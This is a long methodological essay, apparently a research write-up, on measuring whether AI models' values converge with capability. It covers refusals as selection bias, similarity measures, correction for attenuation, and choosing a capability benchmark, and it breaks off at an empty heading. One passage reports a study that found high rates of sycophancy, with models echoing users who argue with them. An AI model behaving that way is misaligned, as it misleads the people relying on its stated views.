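Where models reasoned at length, the largest format pulls shrank. Sonnet 4.5's overall pull moved 0.70 towards zero. Luna's overall pull hardly changed, although its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Turning thinking on can therefore make models more alike by removing pulls that differ between them, or less alike by removing pulls they share. If only the more capable half of the models can think, leaving each model at its default setting will mix this effect into the capability trend. It is safest to collect answers with thinking on and off where possible, and to record how many reasoning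 tokens each model used.

### Refusals as selection

Models don't refuse at random, so refusals can change the measured agreement between two models even when their values stay the same. Suppose two models would agree on 90% of 60 easy items and 50% of 40 contested ones. Over all 100 items they would agree on 54 + 20, or 74%. If both refuse the contested items, measured agreement rises to 90% if the analyst drops those items, or 94% if the analyst scores each joint refusal as a match.

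Value surveys lose contested questions when models refuse to answer them. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to the European Social Survey and excluded questions that at least one model refused to answer. The excluded questions included the two that human respondents most often declined, which asked where they place themselves on the left-right scale and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

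One model can also account for nearly all refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) collected 720 responses from three models to prompts about people of different nationalities. All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1. In one of the two datasets, Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans.

Whether a model refuses depends on the prompt as much as the topic. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations when users asked for its opinion directly, while no model refused more than 1% of the time when users argued with it. Arguing with a model can therefore recover answers it refuses to give when asked directly, but the same study found high rates of sycophancy in these conversations, so some of the recovered answers may only echo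 the user.

Thinking mode can have an even larger effect. Huang reports that Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate two veterinary dilemmas with thinking off or at low effort, but none with a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens. Across the study, it typically used only seven tokens of that budget.

Refusals are easy to miscount. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't" and at first missed 20 refusals because Llama wrote them with a curly apostrophe. Without those 20, the refusal rate for North Koreans in the second dataset appeared to be 1.15 times the rate for Americans, when it was actually 1.76 times. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes the same mistake, which caused refusals to be logged as formatting failures. Analysts should read a sample of the replies their software rejects.

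### Four ways to handle missing answers

The example above shows how much the choice of treatment matters.

| Treatment | Agreement in the example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Drop refused items | 90% | The models would agree on refused items as often as on the others |
| Code refusals separately | 90% on 60 items, with joint refusals on the other 40 | None about the missing answers |
| Impute the missing answers | Between 54% and 94% | The method predicts whether the models would agree |
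| Compute worst-case bounds | 54% to 94% | None about the missing answers |

**Dropping** missing answers is harmless if they are scattered at random. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), for example, found no pattern in the answers missing from Llama's questionnaires. But randomness is a poor assumption for refusals on sensitive subjects. If a model refuses in only one order of the options, the analyst should also drop its answer in the other order, because nothing cancels the effect of option position on that answer.

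**Coding refusals separately** from answers keeps them visible in the results. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates alongside the content of the answers, with a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. Separate coding also makes it possible to test whether models refuse the same items. If two models each refused 40 of 100 items independently, about 16 items would be refused by both. Refusing the same 40 would be a real similarity, though it may reflect their developers' policies on sensitive topics more than any ranking of outcomes.

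A prompt can also offer "prefer not to answer" as an option. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, found that when models had this option but still chose a side, their preferences closely matched those from a forced choice. Abstention therefore did little to distort the overall pattern, at least in that study.

**Imputation** fills each gap with a predicted answer. The main analysis in *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, excludes refusals, and a second analysis replaces them with the item's most common response. This replacement can mislead a convergence test if the most common response comes from the whole fleet, because two models that refuse the same item would then receive the same answer. The example would give 94% again. A better source is the same model's answer to another wording of the question. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language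 Models* (2026) found that common measures of predictive accuracy are poor guides to the quality of imputed survey data. For a convergence test, imputation has to reproduce the relationship between two models' answers, but that relationship is unknown.

**Worst-case bounds** give the range of possible agreement rates without guessing the missing answers. Assuming the models disagree on every missing item gives 54%, and assuming they agree on every one gives 94%. For an agreement rate, the width of the range equals the share of missing items, so if 5% are missing, the range is only 5 points wide. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes that such bounds are valid under minimal assumptions but become wide when much of the data is missing. With 40% missing, the bounds aren't very informative, but they do show how much of any narrower answer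 comes from assumptions.

### When refusal rates follow capability

If every pair of models lost the same items, dropping them would raise all the similarities but might leave the trend intact. Dropping refusals is more misleading when the refusal rate changes with capability. Suppose that weak models answer all 100 items in the example, while strong models refuse the 40 contested ones. Dropping refusals gives 74% agreement among the weak models and 90% among the strong ones. Similarity appears to rise by 16 points with capability, although underlying agreement is the same at both levels. If the weak models refused the contested items instead, similarity would falsely appear to fall with capability.

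A model's size doesn't predict whether it will refuse more or less often. *Poli-Bias* (2026) asked models about international conflicts and found that GPT-OSS-120B fully refused in 21.1% of responses, compared with 0.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model refused less often than the smaller one, at 10.6% compared with 22.2%.

Keeping only the items that every model answered gives all pairs the same test, so differences in which items are compared no longer distort the trend. But the result then applies only to those items, and one model that refuses often can remove most of the contested questions for every model. Dropping models with missing answers is no better, because it changes the range of capability over which an analyst can look for a trend. Hung had to exclude Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4% of the time, and two much older models built on Llama 3.1.

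Bounds reflect the uncertainty better here. In the example, agreement is 74% among the weak models and between 54% and 94% among the strong ones, so the data don't show whether agreement rises or falls with capability.

Refusals can also create false excess convergence when the baseline comes from control questions. Models rarely refuse to answer a control question such as which of two distances is longer, so dropping refusals removes contested value questions but leaves the difficult controls in place. This raises similarity only on the value questions. The analyst should match the remaining value questions to controls whose options are equally close, and repeat the comparison for each way of handling refusals.

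### A public protocol

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) made many of these choices publicly in *AI Values Dashboard*. They asked models to choose between prominent people, companies and countries, and used the answers to rank the options. The dashboard shows Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and the group also evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In its published method, the Center for AI Safety asks the model about every pair once in each order, with thinking disabled. The model gives a brief reason, then picks A or B. The researchers drop refusals and unreadable replies, fit a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining choices, and publish the prompts and results for download.

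Asking in both orders cancels a steady pull towards one position, but one answer per order isn't enough to show whether a model has that pull. A model that changes its choice when the order changes may be biased towards one position or may be undecided. The published files label such a pair a "tie", and give the same label to refusals. Two models with a tie on the same pair might therefore each be undecided, biased towards one position, or unwilling to answer, and an analyst who counts ties as matches risks repeating the 94% error. The files also list a winner for each order, which should help to separate these cases.

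Even with thinking disabled, writing the brief reason involves a small amount of reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may not have been able to run with thinking off. Hung found that the preview version returned an error whenever reasoning was off, and Madur used a smaller Gemini model because the Pro version did not allow minimal thinking.

The dashboard also offers four questions about people, including whom the model trusts more to do the right thing and whom it cares about more. Comparing one model's trust ranking with another's care ranking, as in a crossed-format test, could produce a low correlation simply because the models distinguish trust from care. It would be cleaner to compare rankings of the same people under several paraphrases of one question.

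## Measuring similarity without mistaking consistency for agreement

Once the models have answered, the analyst calculates a single number for how similar each pair is. Five measures are in common use, and they can give different results about whether a group of models is converging because each ignores something different.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | The directions of two value vectors | How spread out each vector is |
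| Pearson correlation | The two vectors after subtracting each one's own mean | The mean and spread of each vector, and any relationship that isn't a straight line |
| Spearman correlation | The two rankings of outcomes | The size of the gaps between outcomes |
| Agreement rate | The option each model picks | How strongly it prefers that option |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | The probability that each model picks an option | Whether the two models favour the same option |

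Cosine similarity depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. If one model scores three outcomes at 11, 12 and 13, and another scores them at 13, 12 and 11, their preferences are exactly opposed, yet the cosine is 0.99. Subtracting each vector's own mean turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation, which is −1 here.

The Pearson correlation gives most weight to the outcomes furthest from the mean, so a few extreme ones can dominate it. The Spearman correlation avoids this by using ranks, but it counts a swap between two nearly tied outcomes as a disagreement. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares seven models' scores for the same texts and reports both correlations. The average correlation between models was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.23 for a measure called the specificity ratio, so how alike the models seem depends heavily on what they are scoring.

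Agreement rates are the easiest to understand and the easiest to misread. On the questions of the *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time. That sounds high next to the 50% expected from two coin flips. But if both models happened to favour the same kind of answer 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa allows for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which gives 0.16/0.42, or 0.38. The gap between the two figures can be large in practice. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), Gemini and GPT-4o-mini labelled lyrics for signs of "seeking belonging", and their raw agreement stayed relatively high although kappa was only 0.337. (Exam answers need a further correction for accuracy, because two models that are usually right will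 usually agree.)

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between two probability distributions. If one model picks outcome x with probability p and another with probability q, it is

JSD = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H is the entropy in bits, a measure of how uncertain the choice is. The result runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for certain and opposite choices. Two models that choose x 60% and 40% of the time favour different outcomes, but their divergence is only 0.03. Two models that choose x 60% and 99% of the time favour the same outcome, and their divergence is 0.21. This matters for convergence because weak models are often undecided. A group of them, all close to 50% on most questions, will look nearly identical by this measure and nearly unrelated by correlation. The same answers can therefore show divergence with capability under one measure and convergence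 under another.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Correlation has its own problem with undecided models, and simple algebra shows how large it is. Let x and y be the measured value vectors of two models. Each is the sum of a stable part, which would remain if the analyst averaged over endless repetitions, and noise:

x = t + e  and  y = u + f

If the noise is independent of the stable parts, and each model's noise is independent of the other's, the noise adds nothing to the covariance of x and y. It does add to their variances. So

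Cov(x, y) = Cov(t, u)

r_observed = Cov(t, u) / √(Var(x) Var(y)) = r_true × √(ρₓ ρᵧ)

where ρₓ = Var(t)/Var(x) is the *reliability* of x, the share of its variance that is stable. It is also the correlation between two independent measurements of the same model, since they share t and nothing else. Statisticians call the shrinkage *attenuation*, and Charles Spearman published the correction for it in 1904.

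If the true correlation between every pair of models is 0.8, two weak models with a reliability of 0.4 each will have an observed correlation of 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. Two strong models with a reliability of 0.9 each will have an observed correlation of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a weak model and a strong one, it will be 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.9), or 0.48. Similarity appears to more than double as capability rises, even though the true correlation is the same for every pair.

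Switching to another measure doesn't help much. If the utilities are normally distributed, the share of outcome pairs that two vectors put in the same order is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This share rises from 60% for the weak models to 76% for the strong ones. If every vector has a variance of 1, the standard deviation that Mazeika and colleagues tracked among models with similar exam scores would fall from about 0.82 to about 0.53.

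### Estimating reliability

One way to estimate reliability is to put the whole list of questions to a model twice, fit a value vector to each run, and correlate the two vectors. Another way, which takes fewer queries, is to collect the answers once and split them at random into halves. The analyst splits the answers rather than the outcomes, so that each half still covers the full list, and keeps both orders of the options in each half.

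A vector fitted to half the answers is noisier than one fitted to all of them, so the correlation between halves understates the reliability of the full vector. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If one batch of answers has reliability ρ, then K batches together have reliability

ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With K = 2, a correlation of 0.6 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.75 for the two combined. By the same formula, raising a weak model's reliability from 0.4 to 0.9 takes 13.5 times as many answers.

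Repetition helps only if the noise changes from one repetition to the next. If the software always returns the model's most likely answer, every repetition gives the same vector and the reliability appears to be 1. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, faced this problem with exam answers and instead varied the prompts by combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the options. A single combination was a poor measure of which questions were hard for a model, with a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model they tested.

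Only some prompt changes count as noise. Li and Ni average over a prompt feature, such as wording or option order, if its settings are interchangeable and the result isn't reported for a particular setting. They analyse other features separately, because averaging can hide a reversal in which model does better. On one exam, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples and lost by 16.6 when it contained two. In a study of values, thinking mode is a feature to analyse separately.

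Mazeika and colleagues ran robustness checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the resulting correlations are in effect reliabilities. Computing the same correlations for the weakest models in their grid would show how much of the trend is due to attenuation.

### When the correction breaks down

The analyst corrects an observed correlation by dividing it by √(ρₓρᵧ). In the worked example, 0.32/0.4 and 0.72/0.9 both give 0.8, so the trend disappears. The correction is only approximate when applied to rank correlations, as in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026).

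Dividing by a reliability also assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. A shared position bias breaks this assumption and raises the observed correlation, and the division then enlarges that increase. Li and Ni simulated two measurements taken from the same run and found that an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate. They avoided this by taking the two measurements from different runs. The equivalent for values is to fit one model's vector to one set of wordings and the other model's to a different set.

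Low reliability causes a worse problem, since the correction then divides by a small, uncertain number and gives erratic results. Li and Ni correlated two measures of how hard a photograph is for a neural network to classify, using two training runs and about 500 photographs in each of 100 categories. In 70 of the categories, the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were negative, which leaves the square root undefined. Li and Ni also prove that, under mild conditions, the correction's mean squared error is infinite even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs.

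Capping the impossible values at 1 isn't a good fix. In a simulation with 50 items and a reliability of 0.2, it produced a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 without correction. Discarding the least reliable measurements requires choosing a minimum reliability, and in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) the corrected result changed with that minimum.

Li and Ni propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. Otherwise, they report the uncorrected figure and label it as such. With 50 items and a reliability of 0.2, the rule left the figure uncorrected in 87% of simulated runs. With 500 items, it led to a correction in most runs and cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Lists of ten or fifteen outcomes are therefore probably too short for the rule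 to help. Mazeika and colleagues' list of 500 is probably long enough, although fitted utilities may not satisfy the rule's assumption of independent, normally distributed noise.

Used carelessly, this rule would make a test for convergence worse, because it is most likely to leave weak models' scores uncorrected. Their similarity would stay at 0.32 while that of the strong models rose to 0.8. An analyst should leave the uncorrected pairs out of the trend and report how many there were, even though this narrows the range of capability the trend covers.

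A simpler option is to discard answers from the strong models until their vectors are as unreliable as those of the weak ones. Going from a reliability of 0.9 to 0.4 means keeping about 7% of the answers. Every pair in the example would then correlate at about 0.32, and the false trend would disappear. This wastes data and doesn't estimate the true similarity, but because it involves no division, it can't produce an impossible correlation such as 24,000.

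### Outcomes that almost everyone ranks alike

Similarity scores can be misleading even when each model's vector is perfectly reliable, because outcomes with an obvious order raise the correlation between every pair of models, including pairs that disagree about all the contested outcomes.

To see how much shared common sense raises the correlation between models, we can split each model's vector into a part common to all models, with variance C, and a part of its own, with variance D. If the models' own parts are unrelated, the correlation between any two vectors is C/(C + D). With C = 4 and D = 1, this is 0.8, the same "true" similarity as in the noise example, even though the models share nothing beyond common sense.

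Two models' utilities can correlate substantially just because both models rate a whole class of outcomes as bad. If a fifth of the outcomes are disasters, and both models place them two standard deviations below the rest, the correlation is 0.39 even if their utilities are otherwise unrelated. A single disaster has little effect in a long list. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities lie roughly between −3 and 3, and one disaster that both models place at −3 in a list of 500 outcomes would produce a correlation of only about 0.02.

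*Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) had 75 models rank broad themes by priority. The models broadly agreed in placing ethics, social good and performance above adaptive capacity and relational integration, but they ordered the themes within each tier differently. One way to keep the agreement between tiers from hiding these differences is to correlate the vectors separately within each kind of outcome and average the results.

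Psychologists have the same problem with people, and they have a more general remedy. Most people describe themselves as more kind than hostile, so any two personality profiles will look alike. Psychologists therefore separate *normative* agreement, which comes from both profiles resembling the average one, from *distinctive* agreement, which is whatever remains. In *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, people's self-descriptions correlated with their mothers' descriptions of them at 0.47 overall, but the distinctive correlation was 0.29.

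### Centring and weighting

The simplest way to isolate the distinctive part is to centre by item, subtracting each outcome's average score from every model's score for that outcome. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* did this with couples' questionnaires before correlating the partners' profiles.

Subtracting the average profile from noisy vectors can create a false correlation between them. Suppose two models hold exactly average values, and the analyst scales every vector to a variance of 1. In a vector with a reliability of 0.4, the average profile appears at only 63% of full strength (√0.4), because the rest of the variance is noise. Subtracting the full profile therefore leaves a negative copy of it in both vectors, so they correlate at 0.18 although neither model has distinctive values. At a reliability of 0.9, the correlation is only 0.03. Weak models, whose vectors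 are less reliable, would therefore look more alike than strong ones, which could hide real convergence.

Regression avoids this by letting the strength of the profile differ between vectors. The analyst fits each model's vector as a multiple of the average profile and correlates the residuals. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* used this approach to compare people's partner preferences on two occasions 13 years apart. The correlation was 0.73 before the adjustment and 0.53 after.

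With either method, the analyst must then re-estimate reliability, because the common part was also the easiest to measure. If the common part has a variance of 4, the distinctive part 1 and the noise 1, the original vector has a reliability of 5/6, or 0.83. Removing the common part lowers this to 1/2, or 0.5. Using the old reliability to correct the new correlation would leave much of the attenuation in place.

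**Weighting contested items** keeps the original scores but counts the obvious comparisons less. If a share p of a human reference group prefers outcome x to outcome y, the comparison could get a weight of 4p(1 − p). An even split then counts fully, and a comparison that 99% of people answer alike gets a weight of about 0.04. The weights shouldn't come from the fleet, since favoring questions on which its members disagree would build disagreement into the result. Contested comparisons also tend to have the noisiest answers and the most refusals, so this method too needs a new reliability estimate.

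Standardising each item has nearly the opposite effect, because it gives every item equal influence. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* did this by converting every trait to units of its own standard deviation. With value vectors, this would magnify the tiny differences in how models rate an asteroid impact, and those differences may be mostly noise.

The average has to come from outside the fleet, because subtracting the fleet's own average hides convergence and distorts the correlations that remain. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) examines how this subtraction affects correlations between brain scans, and the algebra is the same for models. In a fleet of two, the residuals are exact opposites, so their correlation is always −1. Two simulated patterns that began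 with a correlation of 0.3 ended at exactly −1.

In a larger set of models, the residuals for each outcome must add up to zero. So if the n models' residuals have equal variance, their average correlation must be −1/(n − 1), or −0.05 for the 21 models in Mazeika and colleagues' grid. This average is the same whether the models' values were nearly identical or unrelated to begin with, so it can't measure convergence.

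Centring also makes individual correlations hard to interpret. Suppose four models are identical and a fifth correlates with them at 0.9. Once all five are centred on their average, the fifth correlates with the others at −1, so a slight difference looks like total opposition. Garrido and colleagues conclude that centred correlations should not count as measures of similarity. Centring can still help to show which models are closer to one another than to the rest, but not how close they are.

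### The Fermi-estimation study

A study of numerical estimates shows how much these choices can change a result. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drank. They measured each error in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. They collected roughly 350 answers per problem from most models and averaged the errors, which removed nearly all the noise.

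Across the 105 pairs of models, the average errors had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.827. A few extreme problems strongly influenced this figure, because the true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰ and the largest error was 142 orders of magnitude, compared with a median of 1.86. The correlation fell to between 0.64 and 0.67 when Fortuna and Bertalanič used ranks, capped the errors at 5, or dropped the problems with the most extreme answers.

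All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically near a million. This shared bias works like a common-item effect because it makes any two models err in the same direction on most problems. Removing a straight-line trend with magnitude reduced the plain Pearson correlation to 0.689, and the various measures ranged from 0.60 to 0.69.

These correlations are between the models' errors, so they don't measure whether the models' values are alike. They are useful here because the same answers give a correlation of 0.83 or about 0.65, depending on how the analyst handles extreme items and shared trends. Values have no answer key, so an analyst can't compute an error for each outcome and has to use an outside average instead.

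The study also offers a check on the attenuation formula. Across problems, single answers correlated at 0.906 when they came from the same model and at 0.591 when they came from different models. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.65, which is within the range of 0.64 to 0.67 found by averaging hundreds of answers. The correction works well here because reliability is high and there are hundreds of problems to estimate it from.

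Substantial similarity remains after these adjustments, and Fortuna and Bertalanič don't claim to know why. Similar training text or the way the problems were written could produce it. Mistakes in the answer key probably aren't the main source, since removing the 29 problems they flagged as suspect changed the models' average error only slightly.

### Whether value vectors predict behaviour

A reliable measurement gives similar results when repeated, but it may not measure anything worth calling a value. A model that always prefers the outcome with the longer description would have a highly reliable vector. If every model did this, they would seem to share values, and no correction for noise would reveal the mistake.

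One test of the vector is whether it predicts a model's answers to open-ended questions as well as its choices between options A and B. Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether each model named the painting with the highest utility in its fitted vector. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, and more capable models did so more often. A weak model's vector is therefore not only noisier but also less able to predict the model's behaviour.

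A researcher named Tim reported more mixed results on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He used an existing set of 43,960 chat questions, each of which lets a model express either of two values, such as legal justice or the sharing of experience. An automated grader had scored how strongly each reply expressed each value. He used these scores to fit a Bradley-Terry ranking of 3,302 values for each model, with a term for questions whose wording favoured one value.

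The rankings predicted held-out comparisons with 88.1% accuracy for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was also low for OpenAI's o3, at 62.6%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was among the four models accurate enough for further tests, so each model's reliability has to be measured directly rather than inferred from its capability. The rankings also differed far more than one would expect if the models' values had converged, and Claude's and Grok's were negatively correlated.

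Tim then tested those four models in longer conversations using Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one AI model questions another over several turns and a grader scores the transcript. Within each model, the value that ranked higher also tended to score higher in conversation, though less dependably for GPT-4.1-mini, whose rankings had smaller gaps between the chosen values. A study of similarity depends on differences between models, and the rankings predicted those differences in behaviour for some pairs of models but not for others. The test covered only twenty pairs of values, chosen because the rankings predicted large differences, so the predictions would probably be less accurate where the expected differences are smaller.

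Refusals were even harder to predict. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, but this generally didn't change whether the model refused. The one exception was Grok-4 on a set of machine-written requests, which he notes could be chance. He suggests that training instils something like hard rules that override other values. If so, two models could have nearly identical value vectors and still refuse different requests.

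## Choosing the measure of capability

A capability-matched null uses a numerical measure of each model's capability, the *capability covariate*, to predict how similar two models' values should be. Candidates include exam scores, indices that combine many exams, the amount of computation used in training, and how well a model predicts ordinary text. A poor choice can make a fleet seem to share values when it doesn't, or hide values it does share.

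The capability measure should predict similarity through competence, meaning how well a model understands the questions and how consistently it answers them. Scores should also vary across models, because otherwise we can't see how similarity changes with capability. Finally, the measure should not depend on a model's values. If a score partly reflects moral views, two models with equal scores will tend to have similar views, and matching on that score will remove some of the convergence the test is meant to detect.

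An analyst can check how closely a capability measure tracks competence without looking at whether any two models agree. In Mazeika and colleagues' data, MMLU accuracy correlated at 0.756 with consistency, meaning how well each model's fitted utilities predicted its choices. The square of that correlation is 0.57, so MMLU leaves 43% of the variation in consistency unexplained. Other things being equal, a measure that explained more of it would be a better choice.

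### What MMLU measures besides capability

MMLU is the obvious candidate because so many models have been scored on it. The benchmark, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Two of the subjects are about morality. Moral Scenarios tests whether a model can predict widespread moral intuitions about everyday situations, and Moral Disputes covers arguments in applied ethics. They have 895 and 346 questions in the public test set, just under 9% of that set.

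*Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) reprints a typical Moral Scenarios question. The narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in one scenario and in the suburbs in the other. The model has to say which of these is clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020", and the four options cover every combination of wrong and not wrong.

This is a question about American opinion, so a model could answer it correctly while holding quite different values. But a model that just gives its own judgement will score well only if that judgement fits American norms. Either way, a high score shows that the model has learned those norms, and a test that matches models on MMLU counts that learning as capability.

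A model that guesses on Moral Scenarios gets about 25%. If another model gets 75% and the two are equal on everything else, their overall MMLU scores will differ by 3.2 points, a big gap among models that all score around 90%. Some of that gap may reflect the question format rather than moral knowledge, because a model must judge two scenarios correctly to earn the mark. A model that judges each scenario correctly 80% of the time will get both right only 64% of the time.

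An analyst who has separate scores for each subject can easily leave out the moral subjects, but some cultural content will remain. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) found that the law and accounting questions implicitly assume American rules, and that many subjects have an American or Western slant. A model trained on more American text can therefore score higher, and that text may also shape its values.

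MMLU is also a flawed measure of capability. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or two correct options. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty. To score above about 93.5% overall, a model has to get credit on some faulty questions, so differences between top scores are a poor guide to capability.

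Some models may also have seen the questions in training, which is known as contamination. Gema and colleagues found that some models matched the official answers to law and formal logic questions at least as often when the questions were faulty as when they were sound. They suggest that these models had memorised the answer key.

A score can also depend on who ran the test. Gema and colleagues list GPT-4 at 0.91 on all the human sexuality questions and at 0.43 on the sound ones alone. Removing faulty questions could cause that drop only if at least 84% of the questions were faulty, and even virology had a far smaller share. The 0.91 came from HELM, a public leaderboard, so the two runs probably differed in their prompts or in how the software extracted the answers.

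Even a standard change to the prompt can change a model's score. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% without them. An analyst should therefore run the capability test the same way on every model, and in the same thinking mode as the value questions. A leaderboard score from a model that reasoned at length doesn't show how well it understands a dilemma when it has to answer immediately.

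### The alternatives to one exam

Any single exam covers only part of the range of capability. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, while guessing gives 25%. The exam couldn't tell them apart, although small models scored well above chance on an easier test of common sense. Older exams are too easy for today's strongest models, which get nearly everything right.

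Harder exams can restore the spread in scores, but they're often short. AIME 25, a mathematics competition that researchers use to test models, has only 30 problems. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each one, its score has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.25 points on the MMLU test set. Very hard mathematics may also be the wrong thing to measure, because two models can differ greatly in their ability to prove theorems and still understand a question about poverty or kayaks equally well.

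**A first principal component** combines many benchmarks into one score. The analyst puts every benchmark on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. Averaging out the quirks of individual tests makes the score more precise. If each of five benchmarks has a reliability of 0.6 as a measure of general capability, and their errors are independent, the average of the five has a reliability of 0.88 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

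If seven of ten benchmarks test mathematics or code, the component will mostly measure mathematics and code, and if one of them is MMLU, it will include MMLU's moral questions. Putting a saturated benchmark on the common scale also magnifies the tiny differences between top models, which may be mostly error. In its basic form, the method needs a score for every model on every benchmark, but older models rarely have scores on newer tests.

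**The Epoch Capabilities Index**, from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with these gaps. It applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so it can place two models with no benchmarks in common on one scale, provided that other models' scores link those benchmarks. This makes it the most convenient choice for a set of models that ranges from weak to frontier. An analyst should still check which benchmarks it includes and record the date, because Epoch updates the index as new results arrive. Small or obscure models may have too few scores for a precise estimate, or none at all.

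**Training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, contains no moral questions and has no ceiling, but it can be a poor guide to competence. Two models with the same compute can differ greatly if one had better data or training methods, or was trained on a stronger model's answers. Model size, which people often use as a rough substitute for compute, has the same weakness. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, UnifiedQA, with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9% on MMLU and beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 because its developers had trained it further on answering questions.

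Many companies also keep these figures secret, so researchers have to guess. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) leaves GPT-4o's size blank in a table of 13 models but puts it at 200 billion parameters in a chart that orders the models by size. Matching on compute may also remove convergence that comes from common training data, because models with more compute have usually been trained on more text, much of it the same.

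**Language-modelling loss** measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It changes smoothly with capability, which helps to separate models that all score at chance on an exam. But models split text into tokens differently, so the analyst should compare their loss per byte, not per token. Calculating the loss requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which most companies don't release. Post-training can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while making it better at answering questions. And if the text comes from Wikipedia, which is in most models' training data, a low loss may partly reflect memorization.

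| Covariate | Spread among 2026 models | Value content | Coverage | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Poor at the top | Moral subjects, American slant | Wide | Faulty and memorised questions |
| First principal component | Good if the tests range from easy to hard | Whatever the tests contain | Models with every score | Choice of tests |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Good | Whatever the tests contain | Good for well-known models | Models with few scores |
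| Training compute | Wide | None directly, but linked to shared text | Poor for closed models | Guesswork, differences in training methods |
| Language-modelling loss | Good for open-weight models | Little, depending on the text | Mostly open-weight models | Post-training, memorised text |

If some of the models being tested are closed, a composite of non-moral benchmarks looks to me like the best of these options in theory, though it takes the most work.

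### How error in the covariate creates a false excess

Matching models on a noisy score doesn't fully match them on capability. Suppose true capability averages 80 points in the fleet and 60 in the reference set, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. The analyst compares fleet and reference models that scored 70.

For a fleet model, 70 is a low score. Half of the variance in scores within each group is error, so the best estimate of the model's true capability is 75, halfway between its score and the fleet's average. For a reference model, 70 is a high score, and the same reasoning gives 65. Fleet models that score 70 are therefore, on average, 10 points more capable than reference models with the same score.

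Suppose that similarity rises by 0.01 for each point of capability and depends on nothing else. Pairs of these fleet models will be 0.10 more similar than pairs of the reference models. Capability explains all of the difference, but the analyst will report it as excess convergence. Statisticians call this *residual confounding*, because some of the confounder's effect remains after the adjustment.

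Averaging four such tests with independent errors would halve the standard deviation of the error to 5. The estimates of true capability would then be 72 and 68, and the false excess would fall to 0.04. An analyst who knows the size of the error can also match on estimated true capability instead of the raw score. The bias disappears if the fleet and the reference set have the same average capability and spread, but that is hard to arrange when the fleet consists of the strongest models.

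Contamination biases the result in the opposite direction, and averaging scores won't remove the bias if the same models have memorised several tests. If memorised answers add 5 points to the fleet's scores and nothing to the reference set's, a fleet model that scores 70 has a true capability of 65, ignoring random error. The null will then predict 0.05 too much similarity, which could hide a real excess of that size.

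### Turning two scores into one

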